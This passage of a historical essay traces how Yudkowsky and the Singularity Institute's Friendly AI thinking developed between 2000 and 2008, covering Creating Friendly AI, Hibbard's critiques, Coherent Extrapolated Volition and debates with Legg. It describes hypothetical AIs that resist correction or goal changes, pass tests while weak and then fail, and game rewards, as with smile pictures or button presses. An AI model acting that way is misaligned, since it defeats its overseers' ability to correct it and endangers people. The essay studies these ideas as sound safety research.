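Garfinkel's other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team working in a basement that finds deep insights and builds an AI able to reprogram itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. Garfinkel argued that progress had instead depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side had suggested. He also thought that Yudkowsky had treated incomplete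 arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, and had never publicly taken his record of failed forecasts into account.

The archive page that misquoted the 2001 forecast contradicts this last point, saying that Yudkowsky publicly cited such predictions as an error. He did disown his early work, asking readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name. He also wrote at length about his early mistakes. But as Garfinkel noted, those essays are mostly about his failure to see how hard it would be to make an AI safe, so they do not amount to an apology for the dates.

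Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked, said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better, and conceded that it might be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky wrote at about twenty. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would later want to correct something in the post. After a long discussion, he wrote that in a second version he would either drop the general claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

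Many who replied accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident but disagreed about how to treat his views. Some wanted to give him less weight than more cautious, better-calibrated researchers. Others preferred to correct for the overconfidence and take the rest of his view very seriously. A forecaster who says 99 per cent when he should say 70 may still have identified a danger that others put at 5. One commenter added that deference is most useful for deciding which of the many possible ideas deserve attention, and matters less for exact probabilities. Another answered that originality and good calibration are separate qualities, so praising someone's originality does not defend their calibration.

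One critic also objected that the list of misses put the debate with Hanson beside two clear failures, as if researchers had agreed that AI progress would be gradual, when many had not. The same critic gave both men a great deal of credit for recognising the importance of AI early, a success the list leaves out.

Events since 2022 have strengthened some of Garfinkel's examples but weakened his main comparison, which was with nanotechnology. AI has continued to need enormous computing power, and it had more than a billion users before any system took over its own development, which is very different from a team building it in a basement. But the nanotechnology forecast failed because nobody could build the technology, and that was not true of AI by late 2026. The early misses are good evidence that Yudkowsky trusted his own technical insight too much and set dates too early. They are weaker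 evidence about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, because that depends on its goals rather than when it arrives.

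## Friendly AI as an added requirement, 2000 to 2002

In the months when Yudkowsky moved his forecast from 2025 to 2008, he also wrote at length about the goals of the AI he expected to build. From autumn 2000 until late 2002, the institute still planned to build a seed AI as soon as it could afford to, but it now believed programmers would have to design the AI's goals.

For about two years, Friendliness was an extra requirement in a project that otherwise kept its aim and urgency. Yudkowsky no longer trusted every superintelligence to become moral by itself, and thought that people could rely on an AI to be benevolent only if its builders designed it that way. But he believed that he had most of the solution, that making the AI Friendly would add little to the work, and that humanity still had to develop AI before nanotechnology. He lost this confidence in late 2002 and stopped preparing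 to write the AI.

### Allowing for a world without objective morality

The change began with a possibility that Yudkowsky had cancelled out of his 1998 argument, that nothing has objective value. In September 2000 he wrote that he had moved to a "split-case scenario" for his own goals, with one case for a world with an objective morality and another for a world without one. He wanted an AI to have the same structure, following an objective morality if it found one and otherwise acting on goals its programmers had suggested. In another message that month, he explained that the AI should not discard these goals merely because they had no ultimate justification. The programmers would have admitted that from the start, so the AI would need a better alternative before it dropped the suggested goals.

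He was confident that he could build such an AI mainly because its abstract goal system would be identical to his own. That is reassuring only if his goals were good and he had described them correctly.

Hal Finney gave a more practical reason for designing the goals. He pointed out on the Extropians list that a seed AI would start as a clever coding aid, then become as smart as a dull human, then an ordinary human, and only later a genius. Its makers would have to direct it in the early stages because, like Eurisko, it could not choose its own goals. Yudkowsky agreed on 5 September, provided that the AI did not move through these stages too quickly. Finney's point holds whether or not there is an objective morality, since even a machine that will eventually discover what is right needs goals before then.

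By 6 November Yudkowsky had admitted to the list that he had been "somewhat cavalier about the issue of Friendly AI". He said this was mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. He now thought he could describe the whole subject in terms of cause and effect, and he was spending as much time on it as anyone could wish.

Yudkowsky told the story again in September 2008, in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*. He recalled that his younger self had never admitted a serious mistake, and had only improved his old strategy by adding a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". But the plan helped him change his mind, because with a fallback he could admit a 10 per cent chance, and later a 20 per cent chance, that he had been wrong without concluding that the world was doomed.

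But because he changed his mind gradually, he did not re-examine the rest of his beliefs. He had based his whole strategy on the assumption that moving towards superintelligence was safe, and in 2008 he thought he should have stopped and reconsidered everything when that assumption failed. Instead he repeated his old arguments against government control of technology, and "he still wanted to charge in, guns blazing". He did not say that he lacked the knowledge to begin, and the institute planned to start coding as soon as it had enough money.

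Documents from 2001 support Yudkowsky's account of his plans, but only part of his account of his beliefs. In June 2001 he described objective morality as "probably nonexistent". He thought he could prove that it did not exist, but he did not entirely trust the proof because it also seemed to rule out a first cause of the universe. He now expected the case he had added as a backup, which is a larger change than he remembered. In the 2008 essay he also gives his younger self some credit for abandoning the open-source AI project after seeing the danger, but his notice on the Plan did not list safety among the reasons for that decision.

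### *Creating Friendly AI*

In September 2000 Yudkowsky took time off from "Coding a Transhuman AI" to write what he expected to be a short supplement about Friendliness. *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced a draft on 18 April. The draft had taken eight months and was 740 kilobytes long, about twice the length of the rest of the work. Yudkowsky's notice for the Foresight Institute, *Friendly AI now open for commentary*, called it the first specific proposal for designing a benevolent AI. The Singularity Institute published version 1.0 on 15 June 2001 as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

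Yudkowsky defined Friendliness by an AI's behaviour, not its internal design. He ruled out any solution that depended on keeping the AI stupid or deceiving it, because such a solution would fail as the AI improved. He answered the objection that nobody can define benevolence by arguing that at least 95 per cent of people would agree that an AI should not exterminate humanity, so programmers had one definite target.

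In Yudkowsky's design, the AI would treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself. If a programmer typed that it had been unfriendly, it would take the message as evidence of what Friendliness is, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. This uncertainty would give it a reason to accept correction, whereas an AI that was certain of its goals would have a reason to resist any change to them. It would also examine why its programmers held their moral views, reject those that came from factual errors or prejudice, and look for similar faults in its own code. In "wisdom tournaments" it would work out how it would have behaved with false information, deliberate biases or half its mind shut down. Meanwhile it would try to fulfil people's requests and to avoid causing pain, death or change that they had not chosen. Yudkowsky wrote that "If the AI stops wanting to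 be Friendly, you've already lost," and for that reason he rejected unbreakable rules like Asimov's.

### How likely failure seemed

Yudkowsky wrote that the future of humanity was at stake and that most forms of unfriendly AI would cause human extinction, but he gave no probability that an AI would turn out unfriendly. He cited Bostrom's list of eleven sudden disasters that could end intelligent life on Earth, in which a badly programmed superintelligence ranked fourth by probability.

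Yudkowsky also thought that people should take even a tiny risk of this kind seriously. During the Manhattan Project, physicists considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They reportedly put the chance at three in a million and wrote a paper showing that it could not happen. Yudkowsky thought Lenat had also taken a real but tiny risk when he first ran Eurisko, since nobody then knew that such a program could not improve itself without limit. Yudkowsky found it disturbing that, as far as he knew, nobody had even considered the possibility.

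Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to follow strict safety standards, like the engineer of a toll bridge. The business planning the bridge should assume that half the expected number of drivers will use it, but the engineer should assume ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. In Yudkowsky's view, AI designers should assume that the AI would go from its first self-improvements to superintelligence within weeks or hours, that it would have its own nanotechnology, and that its programmers had made fundamental philosophical mistakes. He considered a very fast takeoff the most likely outcome in any case.

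Yet Yudkowsky expected to meet these standards comfortably. He wrote that the Singularity should not be a drama, and that afterwards the builders should be able to say that "the issue was never in doubt". He estimated that even a hurried project would spend at least ten times as many hours on the rest of the AI as on Friendliness. He based the estimate on his own theory, which nobody had tested on a working system.

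### Why he still favoured speed

Yudkowsky feared that people would respond to one existential risk by taking on a larger one. In his example, someone rejects a course with a 20 per cent risk of extinction in favour of one with a 95 per cent chance of leading to a 90 per cent risk and a supposed 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk. The chosen course has an 85.5 per cent chance of ending in extinction (0.95 × 0.90), more than four times as high, but it attracts people because it offers some hope of complete safety. He thought proposals to give up AI had the same appeal.

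Yudkowsky still expected AI to protect humanity from nanotechnology, but he now had a separate argument for building it soon. Faster computers make it easier to build an AI, but not obviously easier to give it good goals. He thought anyone able to build an AI on a 2001 desktop computer would have to be vastly smarter than he was, and he hoped they would also know far more about Friendliness. Later builders would need less skill and might not understand the problem at all. He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI was shortly after computers became fast enough.

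This argument is a good reason to start work on Friendliness early, but a weaker one for building the AI early. A faster computer may not make the problem of goals any easier, but researchers may understand it better after ten more years of work. Delay helps only if their understanding improves faster than AI becomes easier to build, and Yudkowsky did not try to estimate either rate.

Yudkowsky proposed a rule for deciding when to run an AI that was not yet obviously safer than any human. The programmers should run it only if further work would reduce the risk by a small amount compared with the danger of some other catastrophe in the meantime. Suppose the AI has a 10 per cent chance of turning out unfriendly, and another year's work would cut this to 8 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent chance of a nanowar that year, humanity's chance of survival is 90 per cent if they run the AI now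 and about 89 per cent (0.97 × 0.92) if they wait. If the chance of a nanowar is only 0.1 per cent, waiting raises the chance of survival to about 92 per cent. The rule is sensible, but how people apply it will depend heavily on whether they expect nanotechnology within a decade.

Yudkowsky called a successful Friendly superintelligence a "Transition Guide" and saw no good reason why, once running, it should not "race at maximum speed" to the greatest power it could obtain. He argued that people fear power because humans evolved to abuse it, and that an AI would not have evolved. He acknowledged that his conclusion depended entirely on the claim that only humans can be corrupted by power.

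### Projects that ignored the problem

Yudkowsky did not expect careless projects to have a great advantage. If Friendliness was only a small part of the work, leaving it out would save less time than a rival could gain through better researchers or more money. He also expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to deal with the problem properly.

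Yudkowsky made an exception for a world with far more computing power than AI required. Programmers could then evolve an AI by trial and error, and making it Friendly would become the largest part of their job. A project that skipped this work would finish first. Yudkowsky thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in these conditions, "but not a hundred". If each project independently had a 5 per cent chance of skipping this work, for example, the chance that none did would be 60 per cent with ten projects but only 0.6 per cent with a hundred.

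Competition also limited the safeguards that a careful project could use. Yudkowsky suggested that a young AI should count its own improvements. After more than 50,000 with no programmer watching, it would drop its goal of growing and call for help, and after another thousand it would shut down its own development until someone came. But he added that these pauses had to be short enough not to give a careless rival the lead.

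The institute sought to influence other AI projects through persuasion. Yudkowsky hoped it would one day employ a "Friendship Evangelist" to help them with their goal systems. This person would stay out of the institute's own AI work and so could sign other companies' confidentiality agreements. Yudkowsky could not sign them, because he expected to be the lead researcher when the institute began coding. He was already trying to persuade Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI at a company called Webmind. In October 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel imagined a Friendly AI growing slowly more intelligent within the human economy. He hoped to convince Goertzel that a sudden takeoff was more likely, or at least that it made sense to prepare for one.

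By June 2002 Yudkowsky also wanted a design that would protect humanity from the faults of the AI's builders. He wrote that the question behind *Creating Friendly AI* was how to "make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are". He hoped to find a method that would lead any team to the same good AI. He warned that if small differences at the start could change the outcome, any imperfection in the programmers would put humanity's existence at risk.

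### The Guidelines and the press

The institute released its "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI" on the same day as version 1.0. The guidelines recommended features that other AI builders might soon need, so that they could make later versions of their systems Friendly without starting again. Some of the wording survives in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard (2003) quoted from four recommendations, which concerned changes to an AI's highest goals, what counts as valid and good, the programmers' intentions, and what counts as mistaken. One required the AI to model the process that led to its own creation.

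*Creating Friendly AI* set different requirements for different projects. Yudkowsky thought that no commercial system of 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, and that a company would not want its data-mining program arguing with the chief executive about layoffs. He wanted a company that seriously expected its AI to surpass humans to add each structural feature one stage before the AI needed it, and to teach the AI the 10 per cent of moral content that would provide 90 per cent of the benefit. The institute itself would work at least two stages ahead and try to supply the rest of the content. It is hard to see how a company could stay one stage ahead in the takeoff Yudkowsky expected, in which an AI might pass through several stages in a day.

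Declan McCullagh, a technology journalist, covered the April draft for *Wired* under the title "Making HAL Your Pal", after the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He then sent part of an e-mail exchange with Yudkowsky to his own mailing list, writing in the subject line that a group had released "Friendly AI guidelines", though the Guidelines did not appear for another two months. On 3 May Ray Kurzweil's website republished the institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), which contrasted Friendly AI with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*.

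Version 1.0 opened with praise from two people already close to this circle. Goertzel called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", and Drexler wrote that the institute had begun to fill one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future.

### Hibbard's critique

Hibbard wanted an AI to learn its values by reinforcement, which makes a program more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. On SL4 in late 2002, he proposed that human happiness should reinforce the AI's behaviour and human unhappiness should discourage it. Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI would choose actions by their expected effect on its goals, without reinforcement of that kind. Hibbard published his full critique on 9 May 2003, and Yudkowsky replied the next day. By then Yudkowsky had become more worried about AI, so his reply is not a reliable guide to his views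 in 2001.

Hibbard's main objection was political. Yudkowsky had written that any rules Congress adopted would probably be unworkable, because legislators would prefer crude restraints and no court could check whether a programmer had understood the theory. Hibbard replied that history shows the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers worth five billion dollars, which only governments and corporations could afford. He thought these owners would build in their own values, such as profit or military power. He argued that only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone's interests, through laws and an agency that monitored AI development.

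Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was worried about the wrong danger. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world: "The problem is people doing it by accident." An organisation that tried to build an AI devoted to its own profit would not take over the world, he argued, because it would not understand AI well enough to make the machine do what it wanted. People who competed to choose the AI's values were only "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could just as easily give it values that represented all of humanity.

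They disagreed largely because they expected different kinds of AI. Yudkowsky wrote that Hibbard's proposals made sense if AIs were powerful tools that improved gradually, at about the same rate for everyone, and if an official could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe. Yudkowsky was concerned with a single AI that improved itself suddenly, and he was willing to leave the rest to ordinary politics. So far Hibbard has been closer on how AI would develop. Large companies own the most capable AIs, run them on very expensive computers and train them partly by reinforcement, and several companies have advanced at a similar pace. But Yudkowsky was right that inspection would be hard, since nobody can yet read an AI's values from its design.

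Hibbard also complained that the Guidelines did not define their key terms. *Creating Friendly AI* based the final definition of Friendliness on what nearly all human minds have in common, which only a superintelligence could work out. Until one did, the programmers would decide what the AI learned, and a wealthy organisation could define "good" or "mistaken" to suit itself. Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He called the theory "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that the lack of a full specification was alarming. A year later, he published a new account of what Friendliness should mean in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

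At the institute's request, Hibbard drafted a regulation that a government could enforce. He remained unhappy with what he saw as the institute's contempt for democracy and the general public, which reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. Yudkowsky no longer expected much even from voluntary rules. He wrote that no guidelines he could produce would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

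## Unfriendly AI as the central danger, from late 2002

In late 2002, Yudkowsky concluded that the AI he had wanted to build in 1997 would have killed everyone, and that he did not yet know how to build one that wouldn't. When he told Hibbard in May 2003 that people were likely to destroy the world by accident, he believed he had nearly done so himself. His accounts of this change of mind date from 2008, and he warned that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the year.

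### What Yudkowsky realized

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced the change to a science fiction story he was trying to write. In the story, a physical effect reached back in time to make a chosen outcome happen, along with any earlier events the outcome required. The effect was not intelligent and did not evolve, yet it could produce results as improbable as anything a clever person or natural selection could make. Yudkowsky had thought of intelligence and evolution as opposites, but with this third example he saw what they had in common. He called anything of this kind an optimization process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

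The idea changed how Yudkowsky pictured an AI. After he released *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* in 2002, a reader, Emil Gilliam, had asked whether his designs stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that engineers probably could not build a completely alien mind, because they would not understand it as they built it. So he had gone on imagining something like a person, who can wonder whether a goal is worth having. The effect in his story simply brought about its outcome, and he could now think of an AI in a similar way, as a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the one whose result scores highest. With a different scoring rule, the same machine would steer towards a completely different future.

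In 2001 Yudkowsky had recommended Friendliness partly as a precaution, and had not been sure that a superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips. Now he thought it could. He reexamined his 1997 design, which was supposed to discover the meaning of life, and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run". He did not explain why, but the reason is probably that a machine that has yet to find its final goal can still collect energy and computers, which are useful for almost any goal, and if no final goal exists, it never stops.

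Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, described a second conclusion, about taking risks. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed, and had given reasons to tolerate the chance of a fundamental mistake. He now saw that such a mistake would have killed him however good his reasons were, just as someone who points a loaded gun at his own head and pulls the trigger will die even if he has a clever argument for each step. Being more careful than every rival would not have saved him either, because, as he put it, "I was not being graded on a curve". He decided that, in his earlier ignorance, he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe.

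Taken literally, that rule is too strict. If doing nothing is also likely to be fatal, as Yudkowsky had believed because of nanotechnology, people may have to act before they have finished checking whether it is safe. But the rule corrects a habit in his earlier reasoning. He had compared his project with other projects and disasters, and treated a favourable comparison almost as if it made the project safe. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he named a related mistake, the belief that calling an idea his "best guess" excused him for acting on it.

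As a result, he stopped preparing to write the AI. He found this hard to admit, because people in the field respected those who had code, or who at least claimed they could start writing it once they had funding. Someone who said "I'm not ready to write code" seemed no different from anyone else who could not build an AI. He also refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, which would have flattered him. Nor would he tell himself that he had never come close because he had no program to run, since he had intended to build one.

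### The argument premise by premise

Yudkowsky gave the new argument its fullest form in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. He was working on it by January 2006 and was circulating a draft by early June. Yudkowsky announced the draft as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect any links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it. Oxford University Press published the chapter as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). With some help from his other writings, the argument runs as follows:

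1. A powerful AI steers the world towards whatever target its design gives it.
2. Few possible targets include human welfare, and an AI with any other target would have reasons to use the resources that people need to live.
3. A self-improving AI may become too powerful to correct before anyone notices a mistake in its target.
4. An AI built without a solution to these problems would therefore probably be lethal.

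To explain the first premise, Yudkowsky (2006) described a passenger whose friend is driving him to an airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict any single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. Similarly, people who knew a superintelligence's target might be able to predict where it would end up, even if they could not foresee what it would do along the way. They could not predict this from its capability alone. Yudkowsky called the mistake of trying to do so the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Predictions that AI will cure cancer or attack with robot armies also leave out why the AI would choose to do so.

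He also did not expect an AI to replace a bad goal with a better one just because it could rewrite its own code. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would have the same kind of reason to refuse a change to that goal.

A commenter called Roko disputed this picture of a mind in 2008. He pointed out that a mind need not rank every possible future on a single fixed scale, and said he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to acquire one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not work that way but thought his insight still held. If Roko was right, the first premise describes only some possible AIs. The others might be easier to influence but would be harder to predict, so the exception is not very reassuring.

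Yudkowsky based the second premise on how much minds could differ. He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Humans resemble one another because complicated adaptations have to become nearly universal before they can be of much use. If an adaptation needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten. People therefore share the same basic emotions and hardly notice them, while an AI would have only the emotions its builders managed to put in.

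An unfriendly AI would not have to hate anybody to be dangerous. In a list of premises he put to Caplan in 2016, Yudkowsky explained that a machine devoted to making paperclips would be dangerous because "you're made out of atoms that it can use to make paperclips".

Yudkowsky argued that AI developers would aim for kindness and miss. He was answering a fair objection that engineers do not pick targets at random, so if nearly all of them want AI to be kind, we can infer little about the result from the number of unkind targets they could have chosen. His example was Hibbard's proposal to reward an AI for human happiness, which in its 2001 version relied on machines that had learned to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. While such an AI was weak, the easiest way for it to produce smiling faces would be to help people. Once it had its own nanotechnology, it might do better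 by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles.

Yudkowsky compared this to a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to find camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. It failed in the army's own tests because the tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so it had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be invented, but this kind of failure is real. He also rejected the idea that a clever AI would realise what its programmers had meant and do that instead. Programmers do not give the code to an AI for approval, he argued, because "The code is the AI."

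Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tanks did not apply to reinforcement learning in general. He had also replaced his proposal in 2004 with one in which people's agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that many researchers had made similar mistakes and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his. Hibbard's revision would catch a machine that mistook a drawing for a happy person, provided that the machine still depended on honest answers from people and had not found a way to control those answers. Researchers have since seen many trained systems score well on a measure while defeating its purpose. This supports Yudkowsky's view that builders can easily give a machine the wrong goal, but those systems were not powerful enough to show whether such a mistake would be fatal.

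The third premise made such mistakes much more serious. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. They pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and levelled off, until they moved the rod another twelve inches and the radiation kept rising. This depended on the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. If each self-improvement by an AI leads on average to 0.9994 more, the first will produce about 1,667 in total, counting itself, before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.0006 more, the total has no limit. Programmers could therefore work at a steady pace, see modest results for years and then cross the threshold with one small change.

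Before that point, the programmers are smarter than the AI and can rewrite it. Afterwards they can change it only with its consent, and an AI with the wrong goal has reason to refuse. The smile-maximizing machine would pass every test while it was weak and fail only when nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky still expected a sharp jump in intelligence, but he added that a design made to survive one would also work if none came.

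Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about such jumps in their 2008 debate. Since then, AI has advanced through a long series of systems, and developers have been able to correct faults in one before building the next. This is evidence against the premise as a description of AI so far, but weaker evidence about a machine intelligent enough to hide a fault or resist correction, for which one failure might still be enough.

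Yudkowsky's conclusion was a judgement about likelihood, but he gave no figure. He said nobody could calculate the risk from past cases, as they could for asteroid strikes, and he urged readers not to make claims about every possible AI. The outcome he considered unacceptable was "succeeding at AI and failing at Friendly AI", and he still thought faster computers made it more likely. He did not consider failure at AI a problem in itself.

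### "Collective Volition"

In May 2004, Yudkowsky tried to describe a good target for an AI in his essay "Collective Volition", which he later renamed "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". He divided the problem of Friendly AI into three parts. Builders had to keep the AI's target stable while it rewrote itself, which he considered relatively straightforward in theory. They also had to choose something nice for the AI to do. The hard part, he wrote, was finding a way to specify targets that did not automatically kill everyone. For example, an AI rewarded whenever a user pressed a button might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward.

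The essay is mostly about the second problem. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but does not help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew which box held the diamond. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where those wishes agreed and leave other matters open.

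Yudkowsky used three measures to decide how far to trust such a calculation. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's wishes become as the AI extends them, "muddle" is how much they contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI should need much less certainty to prevent something than to impose it, and that it should call a programmer or shut down if its predictions became too chaotic. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that some of these rules did not belong in the starting design, and he left the correction in the text.

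The procedure was meant only as a starting point, and humanity's volition might replace it with another procedure or with something that was not an AI at all. On the SL4 list that June, Yudkowsky explained that the volition itself would make the decisions about the AI's code, so the AI would not be an independent being trying to satisfy it from outside. He wanted the volition to have this freedom because he expected any fixed list of principles to leave things out. People have hundreds of drives, so programmers who copied ten of them perfectly would still leave out most of what people care about. An AI that followed their list might protect everyone from harm but take away everyone's liberty.

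He thought even that outcome was too optimistic for most projects. Programmers careless enough to choose a foolish target would probably also get the technical work wrong, and their AI would simply kill people. When someone asked what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI, he answered that it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He worried more about brilliant, well-meaning researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital, because they were much more likely to finish first and the result would be just as deadly.

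In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) considered the essay an improvement on the institute's guidelines because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken". He repeated his earlier objection that Yudkowsky gave too little weight to politics before the Singularity. Nobody could have carried out the essay's proposal in 2004, because it describes what the AI should calculate but not how. Yudkowsky admitted that the technical problem might be impossible or ill-defined.

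### How the case for speed reversed

The new argument changed the value of haste. In an illustration with invented numbers, a good Singularity is worth 1, a bad Singularity or a nanowar is worth −1, and any other outcome is worth 0. A fast project makes a Singularity more likely and a nanowar less likely than a slow project does.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a Singularity | 50% | 40% |
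| Chance of a nanowar | 20% | 30% |
| Value if every Singularity is good | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Share of Singularities that are bad | 60% | 10% |
| Value after allowing for bad Singularities | −0.3 | 0.02 |

If every Singularity is good, as in the institute's reasoning in 2000, the fast project has a value of 0.3 and the slow project 0.1. If instead 60 per cent of the Singularities a hurried team causes are bad, but only 10 per cent of those a careful team causes, the fast project has a 20 per cent chance of a good Singularity, a 30 per cent chance of a bad one and a 20 per cent chance of a nanowar. Its value is then 0.20 − 0.30 − 0.20, or −0.3. The slow project makes a nanowar more likely but still has the higher value, at 0.36 − 0.04 − 0.30, or 0.02.

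With these figures, the slow project is better only if care reduces the share of bad Singularities to less than half. If the share were 60 per cent in both cases, the slow project would be worth −0.38 and the fast one would still be better, because delay would increase the risk of nanowar without any benefit. So besides the danger of AI, the case for slowing down depends on whether researchers can make real progress on the AI's goals in the time they gain, and on whether the careful team finishes first, since a rival's AI could make its care irrelevant.

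### Objections and replies

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who cofounded DeepMind in 2010, raised both problems in a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He understood Yudkowsky's strategy as solving Friendliness before building a powerful AI. Legg thought that anyone who studied safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building AI, so a group that waited for a solution would be unlikely to build the first powerful AI. In a second comment, he described the institute as one small group trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, because he thought a machine that would "only probably kill us" was better than one that almost certainly would.

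Yudkowsky answered that engineers could not add safety to a finished mind. He described Friendly AI research as AI research with many of the easier designs already ruled out. He also advised Legg to stop thinking about rivals, because nobody who was worrying about time could see how hard the problem was. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, compared last-minute safety work to guessing a secret key. Someone who has found 100 bits of a 150-bit key has about one chance in a million billion (2⁵⁰) of guessing the rest. Finding ten more bits improves the odds to about one in a trillion, which is a thousand times better but still useless. Nesov accepted, however, that people should use a plan they knew had a 1 per cent chance of working if the alternative was almost certain doom.

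Yudkowsky's comparison with a key holds only if partial knowledge is worth almost nothing, while Legg assumed that each precaution would improve the odds by a useful amount. Neither could show that he was right, because no one had a powerful AI to study. Legg was right that very capable AI would come before a solution that met Yudkowsky's standard. Companies, including Legg's own, have since built such systems, and researchers have learned a great deal about safety from experiments on them. No one yet knows whether precautions like Legg's would be enough for a superintelligence.

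Yudkowsky had one other reply to the problem of rivals. He reasoned from his own case that there was a limit to how intelligent a person could be and still charge ahead, so anyone able to build a superintelligence might first see the danger and stop. He called this the last thread on which humanity's fate hung. A later commenter objected that intelligent people may be willing to risk other people's lives, and that institutions put pressure on those who are unwilling. Events have favoured the commenter, as the heads of several leading AI companies have said publicly that AI might cause human extinction and have continued to build it.

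Other critics complained that Yudkowsky had never tested anything. One compared him to a man who spends his whole life thinking about the Great American Novel before he writes a word. Nick Tarleton replied that this would be a sensible way to write if a bad novel could destroy the world. Another critic wanted a formal definition of "Friendly" or quantitative evidence of the danger. Yudkowsky referred readers to his essay on volition, which contains neither. Goertzel was glad that somebody was working on theory but doubted that theory alone would lead to a breakthrough.

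These complaints are justified as far as the evidence goes. Nobody can safely test the claim that an unfriendly superintelligence would kill everyone, but researchers can test some of its premises on weaker systems, such as whether a trained machine learns the goal its makers intended. The institute had no such system in 2008. It argued from analogies with evolution, reactors and tanks, which show how a disaster could happen better than they show how likely it is.

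### The plan to build the AI

The institute still meant to build the AI itself. In "Collective Volition", Yudkowsky imagined it finding the money and the people, solving the technical problems and starting a superintelligence before anyone else built one that could only improve itself. In another message, sent on 9 December 2002, at about the time of his realization, he chose AI over its main alternative, enhancing human intelligence. He wrote that he would like to see organisations work on enhancement and would offer them his ideas if anyone provided at least a hundred million dollars a year. But he thought humanity was not paying enough attention to support such projects, and computers kept getting faster.

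He still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, for the reason he had given in 2001. His attitude to regulation had softened a little since the Principles. He wrote in the chapter that he would not argue for limits on the use of supercomputers in AI research, but would not try hard to oppose such limits either, because a project that understood what it was doing should not need that much computing power.

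Yudkowsky now wanted far stronger evidence of safety before anyone ran the machine. The programmers would wait until the AI was clearly better than they were at checking whether an AI worked properly. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the future the AI predicted and answer only yes or no. Either way, the people who built the AI would decide what counted as enough evidence. The Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004) carried his announcement of the essay. In the announcement, he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume that the entire human species agreed and that he could "go ahead and do it".

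## Staff, donors and the move to Silicon Valley, 2004 to 2008

Once Yudkowsky had decided that a theory of Friendly AI must come before the AI, the institute needed money for years of research that might produce nothing to demonstrate. At the start of 2004 it had one paid researcher and a group of volunteers, and it probably got much of its income from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Over the next five years it gained managers, rich donors and a second research programme that fitted badly with the first.

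### The first staff

The institute announced Tyler Emerson as its executive director on 4 March 2004, ten months after Yudkowsky had told the SL4 list that it needed one. Emerson had worked with John Smart on the first Accelerating Change conference, a meeting at Stanford University about the future of technology. In the first issue of the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) listed his fields as nonprofit management, marketing, fundraising, leadership and planning. He hoped to build a larger community with enough resources to develop Friendly AI.

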